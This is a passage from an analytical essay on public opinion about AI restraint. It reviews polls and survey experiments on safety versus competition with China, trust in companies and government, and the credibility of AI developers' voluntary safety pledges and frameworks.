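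A forced choice also hides how strongly people feel, so a large majority may reflect only a slight preference. Suppose every voter rates safety 8 out of 10 and leadership 7. Asked about each goal separately, voters would say that both matter a great deal, but if they had to choose, all of them would pick safety. If news of a Chinese breakthrough then raised everyone's rating of leadership to 9, they would all pick leadership, even though nobody cared less about safety than before. The majorities for caution have held up in several polls since 2024, so they are probably not that fragile.

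Some groups that publish such polls have an interest in the results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll sponsored by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright. That poll alone warrants caution, but Fox News and Change Research, which don't have the same interest, got similar answers. Pollsters can still use similar wording, though, and few people would reject an option described as "careful".

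### Whom do people trust to hold back?

Americans have little faith in anyone who could slow AI development. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, conducted for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*.

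Public trust in the government is not much higher. The early 2026 Fox News poll found that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the AP-NORC poll about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the subject. People still want the government to act. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Balara's (2026) *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* describes another Fox News poll, in which 77 per cent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

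Perhaps people see a government they distrust as the only body able to stop companies they distrust even more. But when Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry's narrow lead is surprising given the Demand Progress result. It may have come first because voters who wanted government oversight had to split between three answers, which together got 61 per cent. People may also think engineers understand AI best without trusting the companies that employ them to put safety first.

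*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust relates to support for restraint, using a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to.

If a company earns trust by holding back a model, it may also reduce the public's demand for a law that would make every developer hold back. That would give companies that want to avoid regulation an incentive to hold back models, though a company that sincerely wants such a law might regret the effect. But the survey cannot show that trust changes anyone's mind about regulation, because people who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies.

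### Which reasons change minds?

In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to respondents about as much as keeping AI under human control. CBS News found that concern about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Yet no company or government in the earlier cases gave jobs as its main reason for restraint. Some of the public support for their restraint may therefore come from concern about jobs rather than from the reasons they emphasized. That support might disappear if a model turned out to be safe but still put truck drivers out of work.

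To find out whether a reason persuades people, researchers have to give different reasons to similar groups and compare the answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this for rivalry with China in a 2019 report, in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They first told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They gave one group no further argument and assigned the others at random to read one of three short news articles:

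| Message | Person quoted | Effect on opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior official of the National Security Council | Little |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | 27 per cent less agreement with more investment in military AI |
| An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | Little |

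The respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for cooperating with China barely predicted support for investing more in military AI.

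The message about war seems to have worked by making people see a conflict between the two policies, since those who read it were more likely to treat them as alternatives. That fits the polls, in which people support both caution and competition until they are asked to choose. Advocates of restraint may therefore persuade more people by explaining why the country can't have both than by describing the danger more vividly.

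The experiment comes close to testing moral reasons against national-interest ones. The official's message appealed to the national interest and Hawking's to humanity as a whole, and neither had much effect. The effective message was about a war that could kill Americans along with everybody else, which gave people both a moral and a selfish reason. This may suggest, though it doesn't establish, that people respond more to danger than to patriotism or compassion.

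But Hawking's article also mentioned the danger of war. Readers may have reacted to Musk himself, or the appeal to humanity may have made the danger seem less immediate. The message about staying ahead may also have added little, because even the group with no article had read about an arms race. And the statements concerned military AI at a time when hardly anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Opinions were probably vaguer then, and the results may not hold for a public that has since read about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

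Job loss may be a more effective argument for regulation, at least for some people. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that a message about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Fear of losing a job gives workers a more direct personal reason to want limits than Musk's argument about war or Hawking's appeal to humanity.

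### What foreign policy research adds

Political scientists have studied moral and practical reasons in decisions about war for longer than in decisions about AI. In *Mechanisms of Morality*, Kreps and Maxey (2018) used survey experiments to find out why Americans support military intervention to protect foreign civilians, and concluded that a sense of moral obligation mattered most. The public can evidently care enough about foreigners to support a costly policy that brings the United States little direct benefit.

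In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that moral limits on nuclear weapons were weaker than many scholars had assumed. They asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist target, and varied how likely each was to succeed. Many more people preferred the nuclear strike when it had a clear military advantage, so reluctance to use the weapon depended largely on whether it was useful.

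Both findings could apply to AI. A developer that restricts a hacking model to protect hospitals abroad may find Americans more sympathetic than expected. A developer that refuses on principle to build weapons, as Google did in 2018, may lose support if the public comes to believe that AI weapons work much better than the alternatives.

The comparison has limits. Intervention protects civilians whom people may already have seen on television, while the victims of a withheld model are hypothetical and can never be identified. In the nuclear experiment, people chose between two ways of attacking the same enemy. Pausing AI training means doing less for a while, so people may react more to the fear of falling behind than to the moral discomfort of using a terrible weapon.

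A direct test for AI would change only the reason given for a policy and keep the policy, the messenger and the cost the same. Half the respondents could read that a company was delaying a model because the model might help criminals shut down hospitals in any country. The other half could read that the company was delaying it because it might help China catch up. If support differed between the two groups, the stated reason would probably explain the difference. Researchers could then repeat the test abroad, where the reason about China might well reduce support.

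### Seven publics compared

The best international evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

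- their purpose, which was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation
- who would develop them, either governments or technology firms
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

Before each set of choices, people read similar amounts about the benefits and the risks of AI. This makes the design fairer than a poll question that describes one side as careful. On average across all countries, a proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

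A 12-point gap means that proposals for safety won about 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44. But in roughly 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice. The other pairs made people choose between safety and innovation. If safety won *x* per cent of those, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57*x* = 56, so people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time.

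That is a much smaller majority than the 80 per cent Fox News found in the United States in the same month. Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety among the seven countries, so their figure should be somewhat above 60. Careless answers also pull results towards an even split. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed. The main reason for the difference is probably that "innovation" sounds more attractive than "rapid advancement". The public does seem to prefer caution, but by a smaller margin than the headlines suggest.

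The countries agreed on more than might be expected:

| Country | Support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 5.59 | No statistically clear preference | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
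| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, more modestly | No clear preference | International |

The two leading AI powers are the only countries whose people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences tend to reflect their country's competitive position. A leading country may have more to lose from shared rules. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, which makes it easier to see why allied officials objected when Washington decided alone who could use American chips and models. However, the study did not cover those decisions, so its results don't show what people thought of them.

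People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as risky, thought its effects hard to predict or expected it to affect them personally. Left-wing and right-wing people had much the same preferences. Officials who want support for restraint may therefore need to convince people that the danger is real, and can worry less about their ideology. Well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety than others did. Most people who make decisions about AI belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

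None of the proposals mentioned a cost of safety, such as later medical treatments, higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI. The innovation option let respondents express what they value, but they could assume that a safe country would keep innovating anyway. The researchers also tested purposes of regulation rather than justifications for restraint. Someone may want rules that protect people and still disbelieve a company that cites safety as its reason for a delay.

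### How far to trust polls in China

China matters most for the race argument, which assumes that the Chinese government will not slow down. If the Chinese public wanted caution, that would be some evidence that the government could slow down without angering its people. On the 1-to-7 scale, support for regulating AI was higher in China than in the other six countries. But Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal, including proposals to promote innovation, so some of the difference probably reflects a habit of giving high ratings.

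Forced choices avoid that problem because respondents can't choose both proposals. When forced to choose, Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If they had no real preference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The result is significant without the weights the researchers used to make the sample more representative. Many Chinese people probably want safer AI, but it is much less certain that they want it more than faster progress.

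A lack of candour is harder to correct for. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government authority over firms, and they preferred national to international rules. Both answers match what their government does, but they may be sincere, since people who have grown up with a powerful state can reasonably expect it to control new technology. Because China censors political criticism, though, some people may choose the answer that seems safest, and others may never have heard a good argument for the alternative.

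*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, has a related problem because China is the only non-democratic major power in a sample otherwise made up largely of democracies. If Chinese respondents answer differently, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is censorship, national pride, China's position in the AI race or something else. Including Taiwan helps a little because it shares a language and much of its culture with China but has free elections.

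The sample has limits too. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited people through online panels, and before weighting, 46 per cent of the Chinese respondents were in the highest of three education groups. Even a perfect poll would be weaker evidence about policy in China than in the United States, because Xi does not have to face voters. It could show that the public would accept a slowdown, but not that Chinese leaders would choose one.

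### Who would pay?

American polls usually describe the drawback of restraint as slower progress or a lost lead over China. These are national losses that respondents can accept without giving up anything personally. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford dissertation, Singer (2024) asked people in Taiwan to consider a personal sacrifice. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and many Taiwanese believe that other countries' dependence on these chips helps to deter an attack.

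Singer surveyed 2,501 people between 31 May and 20 June 2024. Everyone read that Taiwan's technological advantage helps to protect it. Some also read that either China or the United States was investing billions of dollars and could overtake Taiwan in the most advanced chips within five or ten years. He then asked whether they would support restricting chip exports if this raised the cost of living by 10 per cent. He asked supporters again with a 15 per cent rise and opponents with a 5 per cent rise.

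Reading about Chinese competition made people about 7 per cent more likely to accept the 10 per cent rise. Reading about American competition made no such difference, although the United States could have taken the same market. People apparently responded to the threat from an adversary rather than the prospect of losing an industry. If Americans react in the same way, a government will find it easier to justify denying chips to China than caps on Poland or an order that also cuts off Canadians. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 63 per cent of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 per cent disagreed. This is consistent with the experiment, but the poll question did not mention allies or any cost.

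The effect in Taiwan was modest and concentrated among supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which is wary of Beijing. Voters for the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, were on average 27 per cent less likely than the governing party's voters to accept the higher cost of living. People in their twenties were 11 per cent less likely to accept it than people aged 70 or over. Singer assigned the news about competition at random, but not party or age, so something else about these groups may explain the differences. The differences still suggest that a national-interest reason works best on people who already share the government's view of the enemy.

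Taiwan is also an extreme case. Many of its people believe chips help protect them from invasion, and American voters have no reason to see chatbots that way. The payment was hypothetical too. People can easily accept a 10 per cent rise in a survey and then vote against the government when it happens, and few can say exactly how such a rise would affect their household.

Consumers often separate their opinions about a rival from their purchases. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025. Yet in RAND's survey that spring, 38 per cent of Americans rated their concern about a Chinese lead 10 out of 10. The app was free, and the people who downloaded it may not have been the ones who were worried. Still, its popularity suggests that rivalry alone would not persuade many users to give up a good product.

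Singer's survey for another chapter of the dissertation comes closer to a real purchase. He asked Britons which video cameras their government should buy. British cameras cost £100 or £200 each, and foreign ones of the same quality cost either the same or half as much. The foreign seller was American for some respondents and Chinese for others. He concluded that people prefer technology from friendly countries. Researchers could use the same method for AI by asking how many months people would wait for a better model if the developer used the time to make it safer.

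Public support for delaying AI would probably depend on what people thought the delay would hold up. CBS News found that Americans have some hope that AI will help discover medical treatments. A patient who would accept China catching up by six months might feel differently about waiting six months longer for a drug.

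## What makes a justification lose credit

A company or government that persuades people to accept its restraint may still lose their trust later if it changes course, breaks a promise, or people decide that it stood to gain all along. Much of the research on these situations concerns presidents or polluting firms, so applying it to AI requires some care.

### Changing course

Audience costs are the support a leader loses by backing down from a public commitment. Political scientists usually study them by asking people to judge how a president handled an invented crisis. Most of these experiments involve a threat to fight. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues also tested a promise not to fight, which is closer to a developer's promise to hold back.

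In the summer of 2014, researchers gave 2,226 Americans a story in which one country invades another. The president either threatened to send troops or said the United States would stay out, and then either kept his word or did the opposite. Some participants who read that he changed course also read that he had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with him.

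| What the president said and did | Approval | Approval when he had new information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said he would stay out, and did | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened to fight, but did not | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to fight, and did | 53% | Not tested |
| Said he would stay out, but fought | 41% | 51% |

To isolate the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among those who did not fight, approval was 22 points lower for the president who had threatened to fight. Among those who fought, it was 12 points lower for the president who had promised to stay out. The 12-point penalty is the better guide to Google's and Anthropic's withdrawn pledges, though it may be too high. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found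 a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

A promise to hold back may be easier to break because it is often vaguer. A threat includes the conditions that will trigger it, whereas the president in the story promised to stay out without giving any conditions. Levy and colleagues suspect that many people took him to mean "at this time", though they did not test this. If they are right, Anthropic took a greater risk in 2023 by publishing exact triggers for a pause than a company does by only promising to be careful.

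Citing new information removed most of the penalty for breaking the promise to stay out. It helped the president who dropped a threat even more, making him more popular than one who had stayed out from the start. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), whose idea Levy and colleagues borrowed, had found a smaller such advantage. In their experiment, 39 per cent approved of a leader who backed down after citing new information and 33 per cent approved of one who never got involved, but the difference was not statistically significant.

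Google and Anthropic both said that the world had changed since they made their pledges, and these results suggest that this was a sensible defence. But the experiments presented the new information as fact, backed by experts, whereas a company has to convince people that its information is true and new. Anthropic's 2023 policy had already discussed careless competitors, so the company could not easily present them as a discovery in 2026.

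Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that inconsistency matters much. They call the political damage from failing to carry out a threat "a minor, derivative consideration", because a public that punishes a leader for backing down may simply have wanted him to fight. Similarly, people who were angry with Google in 2025 may have been objecting to AI weapons rather than to the company's broken promise not to build them. The experiment largely avoids this problem because it compared presidents who did the same thing. Outside the experiment, though, people may not notice the inconsistency. Participants read about the promise and the reversal within minutes, while Google's were almost seven years apart.

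Consumers rushed to download Claude during the Pentagon dispute, days after Anthropic loosened its pause pledge, which most of them had probably never heard of.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Nobody can punish a company for breaking a promise without first finding out whether it did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

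The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 had reported what their models could do, but a company would want to advertise that anyway, so keeping this promise is little evidence that it will keep one that conflicts with its interests.

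A company could have kept its word and still scored low, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work that was not public, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. Nobody monitored the promises, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that published nothing had kept them.

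The promises made at the Seoul summit were easier to check in one respect, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept their promises. Four more companies signed later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty still had not published a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in summer 2026.

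A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", so outsiders could not predict what they would do or tell afterwards whether they had kept to their frameworks.

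Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was demanding for a young industry. But immaturity explains only part of the result, because a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. They also scored what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

In the newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The highest grade for safety frameworks was a B−, and two companies failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and said this "moving goalpost" had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

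The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. A panel with other views might have graded more generously. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. However, the reviewers' values affect the finding about pause promises much less than they affect the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

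These researchers show that AI companies often give people grounds for distrust. None of them asked the public what it thought of the companies, so their work doesn't show how much trust the companies lose as a result.

### Promises that may prevent a law

A voluntary promise can make people less interested in a law. Neil Malhotra explained in an article for his business school, Stanford GSB (2019), that firms may do more than the law requires in order to show citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary.

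Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much regulation each group still wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for strict rules in all three groups, even among the activists, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

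That condition makes the result hard to apply to AI. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign the White House accord of September 2026. Voters who read that "America's leading AI companies" had agreed to audits might think nearly everyone had joined, but probably not if they also read about Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers. People may also worry more about a single holdout in AI than in pollution, because one reckless developer could cause a disaster, while one factory usually adds only a little pollution.

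Most Americans still consider federal action urgent despite voluntary promises, but nobody knows how many would think so without the promises. A promise could also increase demand for a law by drawing attention to a danger and showing that companies can afford to deal with it.

Researchers could test directly whether the environmental result applies to AI. They could tell one group that two of eight leading developers had accepted outside audits, tell another group that all eight had, and ask both whether Congress should make audits compulsory. The result would apply if support fell only in the second group.

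A company that asks for a law, as Amodei did in November 2026, can reduce the suspicion that it is trying to avoid one, but it then risks being accused of regulatory capture, as Anthropic has been.

### Good deeds that pay

Many critics dismiss a company's warning because the company benefits from it. According to a commentary on Flux, one possible reason the people who build and sell AI lead the talk about its existential risk is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm AI does now.

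People can judge a good deed harshly when it also benefits the person who does it. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), Newman and Cain asked people to judge a man who worked at a homeless shelter to get closer to a woman there. Participants rated him less moral than a man who took a job in a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the man at the shelter had helped anyone. This harsh judgement went away when Newman and Cain reminded participants that he could have pursued the woman without doing any good.

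People may react to a developer that holds back a model and gains publicity as they would to a volunteer with selfish motives. The developer looks bad because critics compare it with one that holds back a model and gains nothing. It would look better if they compared it with one that released the model. The analogy with volunteers is loose, however, because people expect a business to make money and may forgive it for motives they would dislike in a volunteer.

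Admitting self-interest can make a justification more credible. Forehand and Grier (2003), in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, found that consumers became sceptical mainly when a company obviously stood to gain but claimed to be acting only for the public good. A company that acknowledged its own interest met less scepticism. People apparently objected more to the attempt to hide the motive than to the motive itself.

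If AI companies earn trust by admitting self-interest, Anthropic would have done better in April 2026 to discuss openly whether Mythos Preview was too expensive to offer to everyone. It came closer to admitting self-interest in 2025, when it listed the copying of its models among its reasons for turning away Chinese-owned customers. But a company can't earn trust for a weak argument by admitting that it profits from it, because the admission removes only one reason for suspicion and people still have to judge the argument.

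People may also believe a claim more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests or known opinions. One example is the warning about Fable 5 from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and another is the debate about catastrophe.

### Talk of catastrophe

Some critics say warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

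The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that public debate should not treat the two concerns as "either-or".

Hoes announced the result in a post that dismissed the existential risks as "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects strongly to that phrase but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. She evidently had little sympathy for people who warn about extinction, but her result did not support the accusation against them.

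The experiments measured what people worried about right after reading a few headlines. They cannot show how newspapers and legislators divide their limited time, where distraction might do more damage. They also did not measure whether people trusted a company that talks about catastrophe.

Worry does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the threat relates to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper is a preprint, and its authors work for organisations that campaign on AI or run campaigns for others. They want messages that work, which is some reason to take their criticism of extinction messages seriously, but also a reason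 to be careful about the alternatives they recommend.

The results create a problem for developers, whose moral reasons for restraint are mostly about large disasters. People may believe warnings about these disasters and still care more about a company that does something about their jobs.

A warning can also lose credit when nothing happens, as many people thought nothing had after GPT-2. How much it should lose depends partly on how often sincere warnings visibly come true. Suppose people think a developer is as likely to be sincere as to be seeking attention. Suppose also that one sincere warning in five visibly comes true, because caution prevents some disasters and others arrive late, and that publicity stunts never come true. After one warning with no visible result, the chance that the developer is sincere falls from 50 to 44 per cent. After three, it is 34 per cent. On these numbers,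 people who dismissed the warning about Mythos because of GPT-2 gave a single episode too much weight. Their reaction would have been justified if sincere warnings nearly always came true quickly, but few dangers materialise so reliably or so soon.

### Conditions, outside checks and lasting costs

Researchers who study broken promises mostly recommend making promises more exact. Wang and colleagues want each commitment to state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The same advice applies to the conditions for ending a restraint. Anthropic's condition for a wider release of Mythos-level models was vague, but it still gave outsiders more to check than OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

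Companies seem to find exact conditions the hardest to write. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. An exact promise is credible because it is easier to catch a company breaking it, but a company may prefer a vaguer one for the same reason.

Even a careful company will sometimes need to revise its conditions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and they point out that outsiders then cannot tell whether a company is adapting sensibly or retreating. The experiments with new information suggest that a company can give people a reason to forgive its changes by publishing each one together with what it has learned since the last version. This should work best if independent experts agree that the information is new.

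The British government's tests helped Anthropic by supporting some of its claims about Mythos. Outside verification of a company's promises is much rarer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and most had no senior executive dedicated to risk. The gap between the average company and the best practice was widest in governance, perhaps because other industries have long used auditors and risk officers, a practice AI companies could copy. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler step, which is for companies to report publicly, six months after each promise, what they have done to keep it.

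Governments have begun to penalize companies that violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A million dollars is very little to a company worth more than a trillion, and such a fine might even encourage companies to promise less. The European Union limits this risk by requiring companies that sign its code of practice to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

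A leader can also make backing down more damaging through words. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found in survey experiments that a president's rhetoric alone could change how much approval he would lose by backing down. In Slantchev's theory of military threats, a government uses more physical means to make fighting better for it than backing down. A developer might do the equivalent by putting money in escrow, as Patell and Guest suggest for governments.

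Bearing costs it cannot recover can also make a company more believable, though in Quek's experiments this worked only when the costs were high. In AI, restraint has sometimes brought benefits that offset some of its costs, as when Anthropic gained users after refusing the Pentagon's terms. The more often the public and investors reward restraint, the harder it becomes to tell whether a developer is sincere or is seeking the reward.
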